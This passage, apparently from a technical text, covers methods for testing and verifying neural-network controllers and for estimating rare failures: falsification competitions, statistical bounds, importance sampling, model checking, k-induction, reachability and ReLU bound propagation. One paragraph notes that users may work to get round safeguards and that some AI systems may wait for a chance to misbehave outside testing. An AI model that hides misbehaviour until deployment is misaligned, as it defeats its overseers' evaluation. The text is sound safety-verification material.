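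In version A, the disturbances are at most 0.2. With every value at its maximum, the state falls from 0.5 to 0.45, then 0.425, and keeps falling. The margin never drops below 0.5, so the search finds no violation. But version B is unsafe, and a search of a million random runs on it would also find no violation more than 99.9% of the time.

### How well the tools search

A yearly competition compares falsification tools on simulated cars, aircraft and other machines, some with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had eight tools. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement to find a violation, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers replayed the reported violations wherever their checking software allowed.

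The choice of method strongly affected whether a search found a violation of the 120 speed limit. With a fixed format for the inputs, random search ran 15,000 simulations and found no violation. A tool based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose each new candidate, succeeded in five of ten attempts, after more than 1,100 simulations on average. A newer tool that asks a large language model for candidates succeeded on its first simulation in all ten attempts. Full throttle barely breaks the limit, so an input must keep the throttle near its maximum for almost the whole 20 seconds to cause a violation. Random search is unlikely to generate such an input, but anyone who knows what a throttle does would try it first.

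Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation with their language-model tool. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, a small model needed 25 simulations on average to find a violation of the speed limit, and it failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt named the signals and stated the requirement, the same model needed 1.4 simulations on average and never failed.

With a stronger model, the tool beat or tied with the best 2025 competition entries on 14 of 21 requirements. Its failures were very uneven. For four of those requirements, the table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK is a 2025 entry that fits a simpler linear model to the simulations and computes the worst input for that model.

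| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays within 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Network-controlled magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Steam condenser with a recurrent network holds its pressure | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

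The comparison slightly disadvantages the language model, which had only 100 simulations per attempt. Still, random search found the magnet violation every time, usually in well under 100 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the gear failure to the flat margin, and they report that the method does worse when signal names reveal little about cause and effect. This may be a particular problem with neural controllers, because their faults can be unrelated to anything the signal names suggest.

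The steam condenser is the most useful case for judging a clean result. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and every tool with a reported result on the condenser that year failed in all its attempts. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was probably safe, when a search the year before had broken it ten times out of ten. (Teams could choose how to build their input signals, so FReaK's success may be partly due to its choice of signals.)

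Part-X, one entry in the competition, estimates what fraction of the input space violates the requirement, with 95% confidence limits, even when it finds no violation. It does this by dividing up the space and fitting a statistical model to the margins it has sampled. For one requirement on the gaps between five cars in a line, it found no violation and gave an upper limit of zero, although two other tools each found violations in eight attempts out of ten. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X found a violation in all ten attempts and still gave an upper limit of zero. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these figures in depth. At the least, the limits depend on how well the fitted model describes unsampled parts of the input space, and here it described some of them badly.

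### What clean tests say about the failure rate

There is a much simpler bound that needs no fitted model. Suppose a system violates its requirement on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The probability that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

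(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3/10,000, or 0.0003, which allows 300 violations in a million uses. If the true rate were any higher, 10,000 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

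The bound shrinks slowly, so showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses takes about three billion tests without a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that such rates can matter because AI agents may soon run continuously for more than a billion users.

A bound from random testing also doesn't cover an adversary, who does not draw inputs from the usual distribution. In Version B, a million random runs without a violation give an upper bound of three violations per million. This bound is correct, since the true rate under random disturbances is about two in ten billion. But someone who controls the disturbances can cause a violation in five steps every time.

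Even without an adversary, the inputs in use may differ from those in testing. Suppose one kind of request always causes a failure and makes up one in 100,000 of the test distribution. About 90% of the time, 10,000 tests will produce no failures. If that kind of request becomes one in 100 after release, the system will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses, whereas the bound from the tests allowed 300. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give an example where such a shift is almost certain: the users of an AI system may together put far more effort into getting round its safeguards than its evaluators did. They also consider systems that deliberately wait for a good opportunity to misbehave, whose good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how they behave in use.

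The bound also fails when a search algorithm chooses the tests, because they are no longer independent draws from a distribution. The PGD search that starts at x = 0.6 can run for a thousand steps without moving, so its thousand clean results are one test repeated. An optimiser that has explored widely may give better evidence than the same number of random tests, but no general formula converts its failure to find a violation into a bound on the violation rate. Developers can also break independence by accident if they fix each failure they find and then rerun the same tests. They have then fitted the system to those tests, so a clean second run is weak evidence about new inputs.

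### Estimating rare failures

When a failure is too rare to observe directly, researchers can sometimes estimate its probability by making it more common and correcting for the change. Importance sampling does this by drawing from a second distribution q, the proposal, under which failures happen more often than under the real distribution p. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much less likely it is under p:

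estimate = (1/N) · Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] · fail(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the samples drawn from q, and fail(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Language models suit this method because they assign a computable probability to any text they might produce, so the ratio p/q is known exactly. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of harmful output of around one in 10,000, if the samples come from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers. With 500 samples from the unsteered model, the chance of seeing even one such output would be only about 5%.

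The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) as long as q gives some probability to every failure that p can produce, but an individual estimate can still be far off. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A with probability one in a million and B with probability nine in a million. The proposal q produces A half the time but B only once in a billion samples. Almost every batch of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 cases of A and none of B, and will give an estimate of about one in a million, ten times too low. About one batch in a million will contain a B, which is weighted so heavily that the estimate jumps to around 9, even though a probability can't exceed 1. These rare batches make the average over all batches correct, but nothing in a typical batch shows that its estimate is too low.

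Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by training the proposal, adjusting the original language model's weights to make the failure more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They compared their results with independently estimated probabilities for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 128 samples per estimate were enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over events rarer than one in ten million. That is a wide error by ordinary standards, but plain sampling would need many millions of samples just to see one such event. The count of 128 excludes the computation used to train the proposal. Because the prompts are fixed, the estimates cover only chance in the model's own output, not changes a user might make to the prompt. Yang and colleagues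 also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the samples whether the proposal has missed some other way of failing.

Multilevel splitting breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. It starts with random samples, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and sets a threshold at the lowest score among them. It then copies these samples and changes the copies slightly at random, while keeping them above the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the samples reach failure.

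Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting to estimate the probability that a small language model with one, two or four layers picks a particular token as its next output, given inputs drawn from a specified distribution. They vary the activations in the model's last layer rather than the text. This makes the search smoother, but they first have to fit a distribution to those activations, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the fit. Earlier methods that search over text often find no triggering input for the rarest events and return an estimate of exactly zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety.

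The best estimator also depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method usually beat the strongest alternative. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better, so someone auditing for catastrophic failures might prefer it.

The safety property is false even if the probability of failure is only one in a billion. Importance sampling can sometimes prove the property false directly, because any failing output drawn from the altered model is also a counterexample for the original model if the original could produce it.

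## Checking every run up to a fixed length

A search tests one run at a time, so it can miss a violation no matter how many runs it tries. Bounded model checking covers every run of up to k steps at once, for every permitted starting state and every sequence of disturbances. It either returns a run that violates the property within k steps or proves that none exists, but the proof does not cover later steps.

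### Turning runs into a formula

The method treats the states of a run as unknowns and asks a solver to find them. Write I(s) if s is a permitted starting state, T(s, t) if one step can lead from s to t, and B(s) if the bad event happens in s. A run of k steps with a violation somewhere in it is a solution of:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)]

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Any solution is a witness, because it lists the states of a violating run in order. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no run violates the property in its first k steps. Users normally start with a small k and raise it until they find a violation or the formula becomes too hard to solve.

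*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. One bit per process records whether it is using the resource. The system starts in state 00, and the bad state is 11. In the correct program, either process can take the resource from 00 and must then give it back. The paper then adds a faulty step from 10 to 11. For k = 1, the formula has no solution. For k = 2, the formula has six unknown bits, and the solver returns the path 00, 10, 11.

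The method dates from 1999, and most of the large chip makers adopted it within about three years. They used it mainly to find errors. Biere and colleagues say that in most realistic cases it cannot prove that there are none.

A controller with a neural network needs real numbers as well as bits, and it needs a fresh copy of the network for every step. In the small example, step i contributes these conditions:

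- next x = 0.5xᵢ + uᵢ + wᵢ, with wᵢ between 0 and W
- either xᵢ ≤ 0.75 and uᵢ = 0, or xᵢ ≥ 0.75 and uᵢ = 4(xᵢ − 0.75)

The "either/or" comes from the ReLU unit. Each step adds one such choice, so five steps give 32 combinations. In each combination, the remaining conditions are linear and easy to solve.

The next state in this example rises whenever x or w rises, so the highest reachable value comes from setting the starting x and every w to their maximums. In version B, this gives the witness shown earlier, which first exceeds 1 at the fifth step. The solver therefore finds no solution for any k up to 4 and finds a violating run at k = 5. Someone who stopped at k = 4 would have correctly proved that the first four steps are safe, even though the system is unsafe. In version A there is no solution for any k, but each check covers only its own k, so raising k one step at a time never proves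 that runs of every length are safe.

### How many steps are enough

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, define a completeness threshold as a number of steps such that, if no violation occurs within it, none occurs at all. If a system has a known threshold, checking every run up to that length and finding no violation proves that the system is safe at any length.

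For a finite machine, one such threshold is the diameter measured from the starting states, which is the number of steps needed to reach the farthest reachable state by the shortest route. If a bad state is reachable, it is reachable within that many steps. In the correct version of the two-process program, states 01 and 10 are each one step from 00 and nothing else is reachable, so the diameter is 1. If a check to depth 1 finds no bad state, the program is therefore safe for runs of any length.

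Few systems have a diameter that is both small and easy to compute. A counter with n bits needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach its last value, so checking a 40-bit counter up to its diameter would take about a trillion copies of the step relation. The diameter is also hard to compute, because it requires a proof that every state reached by a longer path can also be reached by a shorter one. Biere and colleagues describe an easier substitute, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This is never less than the diameter, but it can be much greater. If every state of a machine leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, yet a path without repeats can visit every state.

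Clarke and colleagues also explain why the smallest threshold is hard to compute. It is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest violation if the system is unsafe, so finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether the system is safe.

With continuous states, the diameter may be infinite. For example, if x starts at 1 and halves at every step, every step produces a new state. Version A has a diameter of 0, because all runs start in the range from 0 to 0.5 and never leave it. But proving this also proves that version A is safe, so the threshold is no longer needed.

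### How late violations appear

Without a threshold, it would help to know how many steps programs usually run before a violation. Pérez-Acle measured this for 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

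For each program length, half of the violations came within the first six steps. The latest violation came at step 5 among the 4-instruction programs and at step 123 in the whole sample. Violations can occur later in longer programs, so no fixed depth is enough for programs of every length.

These figures are encouraging about random programs, but they have two limitations. Pérez-Acle left out programs that could not be classified, and these could include some with very late violations. Random instructions are also not much like code that somebody wrote for a purpose. For example, Pérez-Acle's control program about square numbers is short and simple but passes every test of 1,000 steps.

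The same experiment shows that a bounded test can report false violations when the requirement, such as confidentiality, is not a safety property. Some programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one list is longer than the other and the test reports a leak. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, failed in this way at every depth from 64 steps upwards.

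### Induction over k steps

A different method, k-induction, can prove a property for all time without a completeness threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, set it out for finite machines such as digital circuits. It has two parts:

1. Base case: no run violates the property in its first k states. This is a bounded model check.
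2. Step case: whenever k states in a row are safe, the next state is safe too.

If both hold, the first k states of any run are safe, so the next one is too, and so is every state after it. A solver also checks the step case, by looking for k safe states in a row followed by a bad one. This formula leaves out the starting condition, so its first state can be any state, including one that no real run reaches.

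One of Sheeran and colleagues' circuits shows why a larger k can help. It holds three bits and at each tick moves each bit one place to the right, with the last bit going to the front. It starts at 100, so it cycles through 100, 010 and 001. Suppose the bad state is 110, which the circuit never reaches. The step case fails for k = 1 because the safe state 101 leads to 110. It also fails for k = 2 because another safe state, 011, leads to 101. It succeeds for k = 3 because only 110 leads to 011, so three safe states in a row never come just before 110.

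Raising k does not always work, because a run through unreachable states may loop among safe states for any number of steps before reaching an unsafe one. Sheeran and colleagues therefore restrict the step case to paths that never repeat a state. A finite machine has only finitely many such paths, so the method then eventually proves every true property. Clarke and colleagues note that the k it needs can still be as large as the completeness threshold.

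In version A of the small example, k-induction on "x is at most 1" fails for every k. The trouble comes from the region where the network pushes upwards. With no disturbance, x = 6/7 (about 0.857) is a fixed point, meaning that a run that starts exactly there stays there. The fixed point is unstable, because each step multiplies any distance from it by 4.5. A run that starts slightly above it goes:

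0.858, 0.861, 0.8745, 0.93525, 1.208625

Four safe states come before a bad one, so the step case fails for k = 4. Starting closer to 6/7 can give any number of safe states before the bad one, so larger values of k fail too. No real run of version A goes above 0.5, but the step case does not use that fact.

These runs never repeat a state, so Sheeran and colleagues' restriction does not exclude them. Storing x as an ordinary 64-bit number would make the machine finite, but this would not help in practice, because there are about 500 trillion such numbers between 0.8 and 6/7, and suitable disturbances can steer x through nearly all of them, one at a time, before it leaves that range. The proof needs a stronger property that excludes the whole region, such as the invariant that x never exceeds 0.5.

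### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues applied k-induction to a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. This is a good test of the method because the physics is simple. For a fixed time step, the next position and velocity are linear in the current ones and in the thrust. Each step therefore adds only linear equations and one copy of the network, which a network verifier can handle.

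They did not use k-induction for the speed limit, which is the safety property in this problem. They used it for progress towards the dock. Distance alone would not do as a measure of progress, since a craft that is drifting away has to slow down before it can turn back. The property they chose is that after k steps at least one of two quantities has fallen by more than a small amount ε:

- |x| + |y|, the distance to the dock measured along the two axes
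- |vx| + |vy|, the speed measured in the same way

If this holds from every state, the craft must eventually move closer. Otherwise its speed would keep falling by ε until it dropped below zero, which is impossible. The proof needs no separate base case because the property has to hold from every state.

The first attempt used the original network, which had two hidden layers of 256 units, and it failed. The verifier was slow and, for many regions, found counterexamples at every k tried. In one counterexample, the craft began almost at rest about half a metre from the dock along each axis, moved steadily away, and turned round only after many steps. Such a run shows only that the craft has made no progress by step k, and the craft may still dock later.

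Mandal and colleagues then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut each hidden layer to 20 units and replaced the smooth activation functions with ReLUs. During training, they rewarded the network for reducing the same axis-by-axis distance that appears in the property. They also removed the current speed and the speed limit from its inputs, and trained it from starting points within 5 metres of the dock instead of 150. The new controller flies almost straight to the dock.

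The proof succeeded for this controller. It covers positions up to 25 metres from the dock and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second, both measured along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided these states into 25 regions and split any region that took too long, ending with 71. The k they needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and all 71 together took just under four hours. Regions near the dock were the hardest. At k = 12 the formula contains twelve copies of the network, or 480 ReLU units, whereas twelve copies of the original network would have had 6,144 hidden units.

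The result falls well short of proving that the craft docks. Mandal and colleagues say they would also need to show that a craft keeps getting closer once it has begun to approach, and they leave this to future work. Their argument also assumes that the progress property holds from every state, but the computation covers only a bounded set of positions and velocities. A craft that drifted out of that set before turning round would need a separate argument.

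They also tried several methods that follow sets of states, but none worked on this problem. One divided positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could lead to some state in the second. If the arrows never formed a loop and never led out of the grid, the craft would have to reach the dock. But loops kept appearing however finely they divided the cells, and every cell had some path out of the grid. Many such paths are spurious, because one arrow may end at one corner of a cell and the next begin at another, so that no single flight follows both. They finally proved both the speed limit and arrival with a certificate, a function of the state that they trained together with the controller.

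### Following sets of states

Most physical systems are harder to analyze than the docking problem. A pendulum or an aircraft follows nonlinear equations, which often give no exact formula for its state at the next control step. Reachability analysis handles such systems by computing with sets. It begins with the set of all starting states, computes a set that is certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats this from each new set up to a time limit. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe up to that limit.

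The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess from each step feeds into the next. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so x halves at every step. A tool that records only the range of u, from −0.5 to 0.5, doesn't record that u is negative when x is positive. It must therefore include the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, and it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true range extends to about 0.001. Practical tools avoid the largest errors by bounding the network's output with functions of its input rather than two constants, but some error remains.

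Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed in 2026 on twelve benchmarks of this kind. The table gives the time three of the tools needed for a proof on some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark and number of control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance (50) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target height (50) | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
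| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training (30) | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training (30) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to its speed limit (40) | no proof | no result | no proof |

The usual way to reduce excess is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately, since smaller sets produce smaller errors. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. Splitting requires much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, because halving the range of each of twelve variables gives 4,096 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

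The two robot controllers have the same architecture and task, but the second was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. Verifying it with CORA took about 1/180 of the computing time needed for the first. As in the docking study, changing the controller made more difference than a moderately better verifier would have.

The last row is a larger version of the docking problem, with 256 units in each hidden layer and starting points 70 to 106 metres away along each axis. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set, in the report's words, "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The starting conditions also leave little margin, because a craft can start at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate in the computed set crosses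 the limit. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities, it completed the proof in seven seconds.

Frequent control steps also make proofs harder. In one benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten seconds to be checked contain 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. Its results table still marks the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk.

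Several other results depend on how a tool modelled the system. In a benchmark based on an aircraft collision avoidance system, the pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations, but the tools fixed a rule for the pilot's choice. For one initial vertical speed, three tools proved that there is no near-collision within ten steps if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. Two of them also found a near-collision from the same starting conditions if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. Similarly, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the network as acting continuously and found a violation.

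An ordinary simulation is not enough to confirm a violation in such a system, because a simulator only approximates the equations of motion. CORA therefore computes a guaranteed enclosure around the violating run. If the whole enclosure enters the forbidden region, the true run does too.

The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers, which is much smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle for a single pass. The results hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, apart from some gains in speed. The field is also small compared with ordinary software verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the organisers of that field's 2026 competition evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs on 36,402 tasks.

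## Proving a property of one pass through a network

A single pass is easier to verify than a closed loop, because an error in a computed set has no later steps in which to grow. Verifiers can therefore handle much larger networks, including image classifiers with several million weights. The question, as before, is whether h(x) > 0 for every input x in a region C. Most current tools approach it in the same order:

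1. Attack. Search C for an input with h(x) ≤ 0, usually by projected gradient descent, and return any such input as a witness.
2. Bound. Compute a number that h certainly never falls below in C. If it is positive, the property holds.
3. Split. If it is not, divide the question into smaller cases and compute a new bound for each.

A run ends when the verifier finds a witness (an input that violates the property), proves the property by finding a positive bound for every case, or times out. The verifier tries the attack first because it takes little compute, and if it finds a witness, the run can stop there.

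### Interval bounds

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Given a range for every input, a weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the top. The sum is highest when these are reversed. A ReLU unit then turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating this layer by layer gives guaranteed limits on the output and takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes.

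A function with one input and two ReLU units shows the weakness of the method:

h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The outputs of the two units add up to |x|, so h(x) = 1.5 − |x|. Its lowest value is 0.5, so the property is true. Interval arithmetic can't prove it, though. Each unit's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and subtracting both maximums gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low because the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the two ranges as independent, even though both units depend on the same x.

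In a deep network, such errors feed into the next layer's ranges and grow.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input z is never negative in the region, the unit passes z through unchanged. If z is never positive, the unit outputs 0. Either way the unit is "stable" and exactly linear, so it causes no error. An unstable unit has a range with l < 0 < u, and its graph has a bend inside that range. A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

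αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The x terms cancel, so the right-hand sides sum to 1. Therefore h(x) ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum and proves the property without splitting.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, works backward from the output. It replaces each unstable unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds h. The minimum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute.

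The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, and it can matter a great deal. Consider a second function on the same range:

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The linear bound is −2.4 with α = 1 for the second unit, −0.4 with α = 0, and −0.15 with the best choice, α = 0.25. A later method, α-CROWN, finds good slopes by gradient ascent, but here even the best slope leaves the bound below zero, so the tool has to split.

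### Branch and bound

Even crude interval bounds can be enough for a proof if the verifier splits the input range. If it splits the range of x in the first example at x = 0, then on each half one unit outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1. The interval bound on each half is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves the property.

The same cut at x = 0 also proves that g is positive for every x from −1 to 1. For x from −1 to 0, both units output 0, so g is 0.6. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs x, and bounding the second from below by a line of slope 0.5 shows that g is at least 0.6 − x + 2·0.5·(x − 0.5) = 0.1.

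Branch and bound does this repeatedly. It keeps a list of open cases, closes each one whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again. A verifier can split in two ways:

- On an input, by cutting its range in half. This works well for networks with few inputs, but a small colour photograph has about 3,000.
- On a unit, by treating "z is at least 0" and "z is at most 0" as separate cases. The unit is then linear in both.

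Unit splitting makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks. After enough splits, every unit is fixed as active or inactive, and a linear-programming solver can solve each remaining case exactly.

When a tool splits on a unit deep inside the network, the condition z ≥ 0 does not correspond to a simple box of inputs, so ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of it. Older tools gave each case to a linear-programming solver, which takes such conditions into account but is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) builds the condition into the bound itself, using an adjustable weight β that is never negative. If z is at least 0 throughout a case, subtracting βz from a lower bound cannot raise it there, so the result is still a valid bound. For example, suppose the bound is 0.5 + x for x between −1 and 1, and the case requires x ≥ 0. If the tool ignores the requirement, the lowest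 value is −0.5. Subtracting βx with β = 1 leaves a constant bound of 0.5.

This calculation consists of the same matrix operations as an ordinary pass, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of cases at once. Wang and colleagues report that their method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. It became part of alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the yearly competition for network verifiers in 2021 and again in 2025 and 2026. Its developers have since added a step that discards the parts of a case where the property already holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

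The difficulty of verifying a property often depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed a set of problems for the 2026 competition that demonstrates this. Their program converts a network into another that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable units. A property that holds for one network also holds for the other, but it is harder to verify on the second.

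### Why no method is fast on every network

With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ cases, and good bounds usually close most of them early. No known method does so on every network, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate the clause "a or b or c":

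y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result, y, is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. The total of y over all n clauses is n exactly when every clause is satisfied, so the safety property "the total is always below n" is violated exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

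The construction also needs a part that restricts each input to 0 or 1, because a network's inputs are real numbers. If every input is 0.5, three of them add up to 1.5, and every clause registers as satisfied. Katz and colleagues added units to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but the condition they imposed also admits 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and another gap in the proof. A pair of units that computes |x − 0.5| is enough to restrict the inputs, since requiring the result to equal 0.5 leaves only 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU units is bounded, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of on-off combinations to try is also bounded.

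Networks with few inputs can still be hard to verify, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units has at most about n^(kd) linear pieces, which a simple algorithm can check one by one. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the bound is about 10⁵¹ pieces. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, but still too many to enumerate. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm can do fundamentally better than this enumeration on every network. If networks can be arbitrarily deep, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

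*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make verification easy in general, as it would if the hard cases all depended on exact coincidences among the weights. Noise does help the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on some artificial problems but fast on average once their numbers are slightly perturbed. Soltanalian's proof uses 3-SAT puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied under every assignment, so the gap between the two outcomes grows with the number of clauses. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight also has a larger total effect in a larger network, but not enough to close the gap, so the noisy network almost always has the same answer as the original puzzle.

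These theorems are all about worst-case networks. Soltanalian says that the result does not mean typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the only way to find out whether they are is to run verifiers on them.

### ACAS Xu since 2017

The longest record of such runs comes from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. When Katz and colleagues studied them in 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only about 20 hidden units, and each of these networks has 300. The best general-purpose solver solved only three of eight simple test problems, with a four-hour limit on each.

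Their own tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method. It assigns trial values to the input and output of every unit and allows a unit's output to disagree temporarily with the ReLU rule. It then corrects the disagreements one at a time and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units fixed all the others.

Reluplex answered 166 of 171 questions about ten properties, using about ten days of computing time in total, and ran out of time on the other five. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours and 548,496 splits, a tiny number compared with 2³⁰⁰ cases.

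The violations it found needed interpretation. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated this property, but the engineers judged this acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. A violation of another property showed that a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

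Katz and colleagues also measured how proof time grows with the size of the region. They checked whether the advisory at one input point could change if each input moved by at most δ. Proving that it could not took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 22 minutes for δ = 0.05 and just over four hours for δ = 0.1.

The competition now uses the same ten properties for a set of 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each, so the whole set takes at most about six hours. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, three tools answered all 186, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding violations in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since all three tools used a graphics processor. Better bounds also matter. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks, bounds and then stops without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

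These proofs still cover only single advisories. Bak and Tran found collisions in simulations that used the same family of networks, so the 139 proofs do not show that the aircraft stay apart.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each set needed votes from at least half of the participants to be included. Its proposer chose the time limits, which were supposed to total no more than six hours. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and they earned no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set received 100, which gives a set of 12 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080.

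Thirteen tools took part, compared with seven in the 2025 results. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
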